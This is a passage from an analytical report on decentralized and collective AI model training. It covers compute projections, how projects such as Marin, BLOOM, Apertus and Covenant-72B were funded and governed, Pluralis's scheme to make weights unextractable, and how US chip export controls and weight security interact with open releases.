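Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years. It does not show the calculation, but the same growth rates give 5.5 years for a gap of about 2,000-fold, so rounding could explain the difference. Counting from December 2025, decentralized developers would catch up in mid-2031, and Epoch AI concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

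The answer depends heavily on the growth rates.

| Starting gap | Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 times | 5 times | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 20 times | 5 times | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 20 times | 5 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 5 times | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 times | 2.5 times | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 times | 5 times | Never |

Growth of 20 times a year now looks too optimistic. The early projects were tiny, which made rapid growth easy. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest runs in the previous section grew eightfold in about 15 months, or a little over five times a year, which is no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but Pluralis-8B, which finished in June 2026, was much smaller than Covenant-72B.

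Even for the two trends to meet in five years, a decentralized network would need an implausible amount of hardware. After five more years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would use 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Finishing that run in 100 days would take around 600 million H100s running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, thirty times as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

A slow network cannot make up for this by training for years, either. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware, the methods and the model become outdated.

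### Idle chips

Epoch AI uses three comparisons to judge how large a decentralized network could become. The most generous is with the world's stock of AI chips, some of which are idle at any given time. The largest datacenter held less than 2% of that stock in December 2025.

Enough chips exist. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 195,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% of peak speed. That is about 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training with 10,000 separate copies of a model is six times less efficient, which would raise the share to about 6%.

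It is much less clear that owners would leave so many chips idle. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and anyone with spare capacity could sell it. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Some capacity will still go unused at night or between jobs, but a network would have to find it in small pieces and give it back at short notice.

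Home computers are another possible source of compute. They mostly fall outside Epoch AI's count, which covers datacenter chips. The Pluralis-8B training run averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, mostly on consumer graphics cards. At that speed, a run the size of Grok 4 would take about 1,800 years. Finishing it in 100 days would take a network 6,400 times as large, with several hundred thousand graphics cards running continuously. Gamers own far more cards than that, but each card would need 24 gigabytes of memory and a fast connection to meet Pluralis-8B's requirements.

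### Folding@home

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, which can help researchers develop drugs. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A training run at that speed would reach:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 44 times the compute of Covenant-72B and more than three times that of Kimi K2.5. It is close to the compute of GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, but only 4% of Grok 4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one datacenter could complete more than twenty such runs a month.

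Epoch AI describes a network of this size as a thirtyfold expansion. That fits the lower speed worked out above for Covenant-72B, 6.9 × 10¹⁶, since Folding@home's peak was 35 times that. The peak was less than three times the higher speed, 9 × 10¹⁷.

Training a model at Folding@home's peak speed would be harder than running its simulations. Volunteers' computers can simulate separate pieces of a protein's movement with little communication, but machines that train a model have to keep exchanging updates. The estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP also assumes that the network stays at its record speed for 100 days and wastes no computation. Pluralis-8B was trained at 63% of a standard cluster's efficiency, and at that rate the useful total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

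### Bitcoin

The people who run the Bitcoin network, known as miners, earn coins by making huge numbers of simple calculations. Epoch AI values their equipment by multiplying the network's speed by the cost of adding capacity. The network performed about 943 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, and a listed mining company reported that each 10¹⁸ cost about $30 million in machines and buildings:

943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

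Epoch AI rounds this to $30 billion and estimates that it would buy an AI datacenter of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's later *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt datacenter at $38 billion. At that price, $30 billion would buy about 0.8 gigawatts, enough for a run of roughly 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still almost five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

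Bitcoin mining machines couldn't be used to train models, because their chips can only perform Bitcoin's calculation. But Bitcoin mining shows how much people will invest in a decentralized network when it pays them. Miners know what a successful calculation earns and can sell the coins immediately. The reward for contributing to a training run depends on the future value of a model that may not turn out well, and that others can copy if its weights are public.

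Bitcoin is also small compared with the AI industry, which was on course to invest almost $1 trillion in chips and datacenters in 2026, or the value of the entire Bitcoin network every eleven days. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than today, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. The three-to-six-year estimate does not follow from growth of 20 times a year, because even a 5,000-fold increase would then take only 2.8 years. To catch the frontier in the five-year calculation, decentralized networks would have to keep growing at the same speed for about two years after reaching the size of Bitcoin.

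### Reaching older frontiers

A decentralized project is more likely to reach a level of capability that the leading companies passed some time ago than to match their current models. That level is fixed, and the compute needed to reach it falls as developers find better training methods and data. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, used only 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so a decentralized project would not need as much compute as Grok 4 to produce a strong model.

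Suppose that decentralized runs grow fivefold a year, in line with the recent runs, and that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The gap to Grok 4 then shrinks fifteenfold a year:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 2.6 years

In a projection starting from March 2026, a decentralized project would produce a model as good as Grok 4 in late 2028, more than three years after Grok 4's release. If the compute used in decentralized training grew 20-fold a year, the project would reach that level about a year earlier.

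Hardware is getting cheaper as well. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 30% a year, and the cost of running models has fallen much faster. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Cheap inference helps with reinforcement learning, where machines spend most of their time generating attempts, but does little to reduce the cost of pre-training.

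Covenant-72B did not benefit much from these improvements. It used 57% as much compute as Llama-2-70B, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2023, and performed about as well. If the compute requirement had fallen threefold every year in between, Covenant-72B should have needed only about a twentieth as much as Llama-2-70B. Making up for slow connections probably used some of the savings. Better methods also help only a team that knows about them and can get the data, and leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

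### If the frontier slows down

Frontier companies may not be able to keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips, which they can do only until they use most of it. In Epoch AI's example, two developers that together use 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total would use about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply. According to Epoch AI, the new computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023.

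Very large training runs may also become inefficient. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that a three-month run above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would leave chips waiting for data much of the time. Larger batches might raise this limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, since machines would need to synchronize less often.

A slowdown at the frontier would help decentralized networks catch up sooner only if they could keep growing through it. A chip shortage would affect both, and companies with long-term contracts would get chips first. If decentralized compute kept growing fivefold a year and frontier growth slowed to 2.5-fold, catching up would still take ten years.

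### What large companies can do with the same methods

Large companies, which have far more chips than decentralized projects, already train models across multiple sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby datacenter buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart.

The main motive is electricity. A utility may be unable to supply ten gigawatts in one place but have a few hundred megawatts to spare in each of many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a ten-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect them. At each training step, the sites would divide a batch of 1.1 billion tokens among them, process it in just under five seconds,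 and then exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second.

Linking the datacenters would require connections of six million gigabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. In 100 days, the system could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4 and about 100,000 times that used for Covenant-72B.

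A company with its own fibre can synchronize all its machines after every step, which avoids the losses that come from letting copies of the model drift apart. It also does not have to check the work of strangers. Where fibre is too expensive or slow to build, the company can use low-communication methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can get the power, because these are simpler to run. That preference could change quickly if power became harder to find, and long-distance training is open to large companies as well as small groups.

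### Competing for scarce hardware

Renting servers with eight B200s each, at about $50 an hour per server, would have cost the active participants in Covenant-72B about $2.4 million over 81 days. A run a thousand times larger would cost about $2.4 billion if such a large customer did not drive up the price. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about three weeks, but it would be an extraordinary amount for a volunteer project or a startup.

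Decentralized projects can't easily avoid the shortage by using consumer hardware, because it needs memory chips too. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's available memory capacity. Expensive memory raises the price of the kind of graphics card that Pluralis-8B required.

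Some projects, such as the open research project Marin, can avoid renting chips because institutions donate hardware. Only the few organisations that own hundreds of thousands of chips could donate enough for a frontier training run.

### Compute beyond the final training run

Comparing only final training runs understates the gap in computing power between decentralized projects and leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A decentralized project can skip some experiments by copying published methods, but it would still need to run its own to adapt those methods to slow connections and unreliable machines.

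The best results now also take a great deal of computation after training. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, came from about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a century of work for a single agent. A network that trained an equally good model would still need thousands of chips to use it this way.

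Like the attempts in reinforcement learning, this work is easy to spread over the internet, because agents on different servers need to exchange only text. Each server, or small group of servers, must be able to hold the whole model, which takes about 24 H100s for a model the size of Kimi K3. Each copy can serve many agents at once. Volunteers could therefore pool their servers to run a large team of agents on an open-weight model, without training a model first.

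## Who organises and pays for models built by collectives

Research collectives rarely own the chips they train on. Since 2020, companies, foundations and governments have lent or given them computing power, usually for one project at a time. Some newer networks pay contributors in tradable tokens instead, and one startup wants contributors to share the income from a finished model. In most of these projects, the suppliers of hardware or money had more power over what happened next than the researchers did.

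### Volunteers with borrowed chips

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. They wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that outsiders could use only through an API. They assembled their own training data, a public dataset of more than 800 gigabytes of text called the Pile, but relied on companies to provide chips for free. Google lent them its AI chips, called TPUs, through the TPU Research Cloud, a programme for researchers. The cloud company CoreWeave then supplied the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out in February 2022 with about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. A year later, EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute with paid staff and corporate donors.

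BigScience, a year-long project that the AI company Hugging Face coordinated, had more than 1,000 participants and the use of a government's supercomputer. French public research bodies granted it time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a machine near Paris. The participants formed working groups on data, model design, evaluation and legal questions, and they published their model, BLOOM, in July 2022. It has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and 384 chips trained it on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages:

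6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

BLOOM's researchers chose the model's languages, data and licence, which forbids some uses. But France owned the computer it was trained on and paid for the computing time, and could have ended the training by withdrawing that grant. Covenant-72B, trained four years later, used only about a quarter more computation than BLOOM.

### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

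David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, hoping to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open-source model. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Google's TPU Research Cloud again provided the chips, and that Marin's model equalled or beat Meta's on 16 of 19 tests. The next model, with 32 billion parameters, began training on spare chips that Google could reclaim at any time. Marin had one full-time employee, who could not keep such a run stable alone.

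Marin then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that wants to give universities access to frontier AI, and grew from one full-time employee to ten. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) states that the nonprofit employs every engineer who works on Marin full-time. Marin now resembles a small laboratory that works in public more than the volunteer group EleutherAI once was.

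The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori made Marin's largest run possible by donating computing power. Marin got the use of 768 Nvidia GB200 chips at CoreWeave from July 15, 2026. Cruz quotes roughly $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s, and at that price a similar number of B200s would cost about $9 million for 80 days. Marin had to move all its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

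The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and it trained on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned training compute for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using 18.75 trillion tokens. This is about five times the compute of Covenant-72B, similar to that of K2-Horizon and around 1/200 of Grok 4's.

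#### Designing for a deadline

The gift's size and timing shaped the model. Dial explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) that the team wanted the best model it could produce by December. It allowed about 25 days for preparation and 80 for training, with 15 in reserve. Every week, the engineers asked whether spending another week speeding up the software would produce a better model than starting training immediately.

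The team mostly kept to designs it had already tried. Two earlier mixture-of-experts runs, each with about a twentieth of the compute, had finished within 1% of their predicted loss. A very different design might have learned faster, but the team would have lost that evidence of stability. Dial argues that this caution suits a project only approaching the frontier, because a research model loses value gradually as its quality falls, while a model that aims to be users' first choice is worth little unless it is the best available.

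#### Publishing decisions as the team made them

Most open-source developers publish their data and code when they release a model. Marin published the design, data recipe and predicted loss on GitHub while the work was under way, and it showed the training loss live. The record includes failures, such as an arithmetic error in the last layer that, in about one run in ten, caused a sudden collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. The engineers found the error by running the new hardware as much as possible before launch and checking the plots by hand. Others training similar models can now avoid it.

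Outsiders can follow and discuss this work, but the staff make the decisions. Hall credits Dial with leading the choice of design and training method, and Will Held with much of the data and evaluation work.

The team also published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. According to Huxiu, the team first trained four small versions, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the full run's computation. It then fitted a curve to their loss and training compute, and extended it to the full-size model.

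Pre-training finished on November 5, 26 days before the date Open Athena had announced. CoreWeave had delivered the chips several weeks early, and the finish was close to what Dial's schedule allowed. In early September, Hall reported that the run was in line with the team's predictions, but most of the training was still to come. Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound because the team meant to keep improving the model as it trained, and the team did change the data mixture along the way. Beating the forecast would therefore be good news for the model but would not show that the original curve was accurate.

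#### Data and the work after pre-training

Marin also depends on other developers for data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a handful of open-source laboratories. The team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and a much smaller amount of text that contained benchmark answers. It sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample from each group. If those laboratories stopped publishing, the next collective would have to collect far more data itself.

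Public data is much scarcer for reinforcement learning. Feuer (2026) notes in *Post-Training in the Open* that other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers and build their own software, which Marin chose not to do. Feuer puts Snowball, a smaller Marin model from October 2026, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Donated chips do not close that gap, because Marin lacks mature training tools and good tasks for the model to practise on.

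### Public supercomputers in Europe

Apertus, the Swiss national model that Mozilla describes, was built by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the project received more than 10 million chip-hours on the centre's Alps supercomputer and money from the board that oversees the federal universities. Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss government, also contributed (Swisscom, 2025).

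Alps used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips to train Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, as The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports. Ten million chip-hours would keep that many chips busy for about 100 days. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, all active, so its training compute was:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about two and a half times Marin's figure and slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, but Apertus was far less capable than Kimi K2.5. Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that some early users called it "unusable". A year later, it had passed four million downloads and was closing the gap with its rivals, but it was still weak on key tasks. CSCS released version 1.5 in July and plans regular updates (CSCS, 2026).

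The team's data rules may be part of the reason. It used only public data and excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of crawling, even when others had collected the text before the owners opted out. Private developers seldom go so far. But Apertus also lacks the mixture-of-experts design that lets Kimi K2.5 get more out of each operation, so we can't tell from its scores how much the data rules lowered them.

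EUROPA, a consortium of the company Domyn and two German research institutes, won a place in an EU competition to build an open model on public supercomputers. The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, support all 24 official EU languages and comply with the AI Act. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes the consortium's first tests, on the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. The test model had 952 billion parameters, about 33 billion of them active.

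Hundreds of scientific projects share the JUPITER supercomputer, which was not built mainly for language models. At first each chip processed only 90 tokens per second. Engineers raised the rate to about 1,300 by reducing the traffic between chips and moving some data into slower memory. On the 384 chips in the test, this would cut the time for a run as long as Marin's from more than 16 years to about 14 months. Using several such groups at once would shorten it further, if other projects could spare the chips. The tests measured speed and did not produce a finished model.

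### Ai2 after Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a nonprofit in Seattle whose Olmo models are among the best-known open-source models. In 2026 it became uncertain whether Ai2 would train another Olmo model from scratch. Lambert, who worked on Olmo until that year, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that changes had clearly been coming since Olmo 3's release, and refers to a "rebuild" at the institute. An anonymous online directory of AI laboratories, labindex, reports that Ai2 lost its chief executive and several key researchers to Microsoft in March, although the year's programmes kept their funding.

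Ai2 has not announced an end to the Olmo series. Its *Newsletter archive* lists a new model, Olmo Hybrid, in March, and in October it released Olmo-core 3, a redesigned system for training large mixture-of-experts models. That release suggests Ai2 has not given up pre-training, although other groups can use the software too. Ai2's news listings from August to November include no new Olmo language model, so the series seems to be paused rather than over.

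Ai2 also receives public support through OMAI, a US National Science Foundation project that provides it with computing power. Ai2 presents OMAI as a national investment in open infrastructure and American leadership. Ai2 is a private nonprofit and decides what to train, but by the tests of ownership and payment, the state partly backs its newer work. Money and chips also do not guarantee that a research team stays together when companies can offer its members much more. Lambert thinks open post-training recipes are falling further behind, and describes many researchers moving to closed laboratories.

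### Paying contributors in tokens

Donations and grants work for a few well-connected projects. Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted Covenant-72B, pays contributors automatically. It creates new units of TAO, a tradable token, and distributes them among subnets, which are separate projects with their own rules for what counts as useful work. On the subnet that trained Covenant-72B, contributors' pay depended on their Gauntlet scores. Subnet organisers also receive a share.

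Contributors pay for servers in ordinary money, so most have to sell some of their tokens. The funds for training come from people who buy TAO, often because they expect its price to rise. Covenant-72B's weights are public, so nobody has to pay to use it. Funding training through token sales lets a network develop a model before it has customers, but ties the network's budget to a volatile price. TAO rose 90% in March 2026, which Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, attributes to Covenant-72B. On April 9, TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. Someone renting a server for $50 an hour had to earn about 0.15 TAO an hour to break even before the fall and 0.18 after it.

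#### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The price fell because Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, against Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves. Three people must approve changes to the network's software, an arrangement Bittensor calls a triumvirate. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the other two and made changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels and selling large amounts of tokens to pressure the company.

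Steeves replied that the departure would lead to Bittensor's first "headless" subnets, which run without an owner in charge. The Block and Unchained both noted that he did not address the specific allegations in these replies.

The same day, a new website, Tao Papers, published some evidence from several whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site claims that computers under Steeves's control proposed, first signed and deployed 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026, and that the other two signers usually approved within minutes, without public discussion. Anyone can count upgrades on a public blockchain, but it is harder to prove who controlled the computers that sent them. The pattern would fit Dare's account, but it would also fit a network whose founder did most of the development, and it does not show that Steeves punished Covenant.

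Dare had a financial interest in the dispute too. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, reports that he sold about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10.2 million, within hours of the announcement.

#### What the successors tried

Community members restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from the published code, without the original team. BlockEden.xyz argues that this supports Bittensor's claim to be decentralized. The restart does show that one company could not take the software away by leaving, although it could take its engineers. One of the restarted subnets, Teutonic, still scheduled its trillion-parameter run for mid-to-late May 2026, within weeks of Covenant AI's departure, but so far it has produced only its 10-billion-parameter model.

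Steeves meanwhile proposed a way to discourage subnet owners from leaving suddenly. They would lock up their tokens for months or years to earn a score that determined their voting power and ownership rights. The score would decline every 30 days unless they locked up more. Owners could no longer sell all their tokens in an afternoon, but people with large holdings and no need for the money would gain influence over everyone else.

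### A model that no participant holds

Pluralis wants contributors to earn money from people who use the model rather than from people who buy a token. Long and colleagues argue that this requires the model to be usable only through the network that trained it.

Giving each participant only one stage of the model is not enough to prevent copying. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. Long and colleagues therefore propose to keep changing the stages so that pieces from different times do not fit together. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its result by V, and the next begins by multiplying what it receives by U. At regular intervals, the two machines choose a random T and make these changes:

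new V = V × T

new U = T⁻¹ × U

Since T⁻¹ cancels T, the two stages together still give the same result. Both machines then delete T.

Suppose V and U are single numbers, 6 and 2, whose product is 12. If T is 3, V is multiplied by 3 to give 18 and U is divided by 3 to give 2/3. If the next T is 5, they become 90 and 2/15. The product is still 12 after each change, but an attacker who copied V after the first change and U after the second gets 18 × 2/15, or 2.4. In a real model, V, U and T are large matrices, so the attacker cannot correct the mismatch by trying a few factors.

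Long and colleagues estimate how likely an attacker is to collect a working set. Let p be the attacker's share of all machines, R the number of copies of the model, S the number of stages and n the number of time steps:

without the changes: (p × R × n)^S

with the changes: (n − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S

With 1% of the machines, five copies and 20 stages, the first expression reaches 1 after 20 steps, so the attack would probably succeed. The second expression is still about 3 in a trillion after 100,000 steps.

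Making the changes every 30 seconds slowed the model by only 3% when running and 1.6% in training. These experiments used models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. An attacker can join mismatched pieces and train the result until it works again, which took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. That would be very expensive for a large model, but it falls short of the standard in Pluralis's 2024 paper, which requires extraction to cost more than training a new model. The method also does not stop a customer from distilling the model through its answers.

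#### Less open as well as less central

Under this scheme, the network can keep its code and data public but not its weights. The model would be closed by this report's definitions, though it would have many owners. Users would send requests to the network and pay for answers, much as they do with Claude. They could not run the model privately, fine-tune it without the network's cooperation or examine the complete weights for hidden behaviour.

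An unextractable model would also be less durable than an open-weight one. Kimi K3.1 Pro will survive as long as one person keeps a copy, but an unextractable model would stop working if all the machines holding any one of its stages left the network for good. Because no participant would have the whole model, a government could not seize it from a single participant, but the public also could not rescue it if the network failed.

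### Nous Research builds on other people's models

Nous Research first used its Psyche network to pre-train a single large model, Consilience. *The Next Phase of Psyche* announces that the company, having shown that the network could handle a 40-billion-parameter model, would now train several models in parallel. Some were ablations, small experiments that change one ingredient at a time to find out what helps. Nous wanted to use them to choose a data mixture for a later model of its own.

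Nous also decided to train a version of its Hermes model on top of Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ByteDance. This was a sensible use of a small budget, since ByteDance had already paid for the pre-training. Nous still intended to pre-train again, but in the meantime its most useful decentralized work depended on a large company's decision to publish weights, as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 had depended on Alibaba's.

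### Who held the decisive resource

| Project | Who decided | Who owned the chips | Who paid | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI's volunteers | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | CoreWeave or the US government |
| BLOOM | International researchers | The French state | Mainly French public bodies | The French government |
| Marin 535B | Open Athena's staff | Probably CoreWeave | The Huang foundation and Open Athena's donors | CoreWeave or the US government |
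| Apertus | Swiss public universities | The Swiss state | Mainly Swiss public bodies | The Swiss government |
| EUROPA | The consortium, on the EU's terms | European public bodies | Largely European taxpayers | The EU or Germany |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Contributors and the companies they rented from | Buyers of TAO | Governments that could trace the servers, or whoever controlled token payments |
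| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | Contributors and Pluralis | Contributors and Pluralis | Pluralis, or a government with power over it |
| Hermes on Psyche | Nous Research | Machines on the Psyche network | Nous's investors, after ByteDance paid for pre-training | Governments with power over Nous |

In the European projects, the decisive resource was supercomputer time, which a state controlled. Marin's was a private gift from the Huang foundation, without which the team would have had the same expertise and data but probably a much smaller model. Nous needed ByteDance's weights, and Pluralis-8B could not run without Pluralis's own coordinating machines. Covenant AI depended most on its income from Bittensor, and if Dare's account is right, one person could cut that off without owning any of the chips.

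Only Covenant-72B comes close to passing all four tests, and it used less than a tenth of the compute that Switzerland gave Apertus. The private alternatives also depend on a few suppliers. Google's free programme supported EleutherAI's early models and Marin's, and CoreWeave provided the hardware for each group's largest model. A government that wanted to restrict American collectives could start with those two companies, and the companies could have much the same effect by ending their support.

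## Plans that depend on one country keeping its lead

A race-based governance plan treats advanced AI as a contest between a few states. It aims to win that contest, deter rivals or agree on joint limits. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took the first approach, with the stated goal of "winning the AI race", according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a bid for outright dominance too dangerous, but their alternative still needs a few governments to control the most capable systems.

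Plans that depend on one country keeping its lead rely mainly on export controls on chips, protection of model weights, threats to sabotage rival projects, and promotion of national models abroad. Open-weight releases already affect all four. Decentralized training runs and research collectives have had less effect so far because their models are much weaker.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls can preserve a lead only if advanced AI requires large numbers of chips and the exporting government can find out who uses them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark results. Sellers would need licences that name each recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said they were. Firmware,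 the basic software inside a chip, could disable a chip that was taken to a prohibited country.

Current American rules are looser. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips going to companies with a Chinese parent.

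Chinese developers can also rent American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese firms computing power from datacenters in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations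 per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

In 100 days at 30% of peak speed, 760 H100s could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. That is four times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could still train a respectable model in one foreign datacenter without reaching the threshold, but training one like Kimi K2.5 would take most of a year.

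Open releases let people get around the limits that chip controls place on training. Someone who downloads Muse Spark Open or Ergo gets the result of an American company's training run without importing the chips. The best Chinese open models also show that the controls have not kept China far from the frontier, although nobody can observe how good those models would have been with unlimited chips.

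A decentralized run is hard to fit into the new rule. The threshold applies to a single datacenter or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. If a customer rented a few servers from each of many unrelated companies and connected them with software like SparseLoCo, those companies' datacenters would probably not count as linked. Morrison Foerster identifies the counting method as a key subject for public comments. The exporter must also know whom the datacenter serves, but a permissionless run has anonymous contributors and may have no headquarters. The gap matters little for now, since Covenant-72B's roughly 200 B200 chips had a combined TPP of about 7 million, which would have been under the threshold even if a single Chinese company had rented them all.

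Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest firmware that lets a chip connect only to approved chips. This could stop someone from assembling smuggled chips into a large cluster. It would probably do less against a network like Covenant-72B, whose servers exchanged compressed files through ordinary online storage.

Collectives such as Marin can legally buy or borrow chips in the United States and then publish the weights for everyone. The Biden administration tried to control weights too, with a January 2025 rule that placed worldwide export controls on those of certain advanced models (Hogan Lovells, 2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category for weights.

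The best defense of chip controls is that a model is of limited use without the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 needs about 24 H100s, so 760 H100s could hold 31 copies. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it could run about seven times as many copies of the same open model. Export controls can preserve that advantage even when everyone has the weights, and they limit who can train the next model.

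### Protecting model weights from theft

A secret model gives its owner an advantage only while nobody else has the weights or an equally good model. Hendrycks and colleagues think American companies can realistically protect their weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who want to publish them, but not from the most capable foreign governments. Closing off every route for espionage could take years and would mean removing many foreign researchers. Chinese nationals alone make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that driving foreign researchers out would damage the lead the security was meant to protect.

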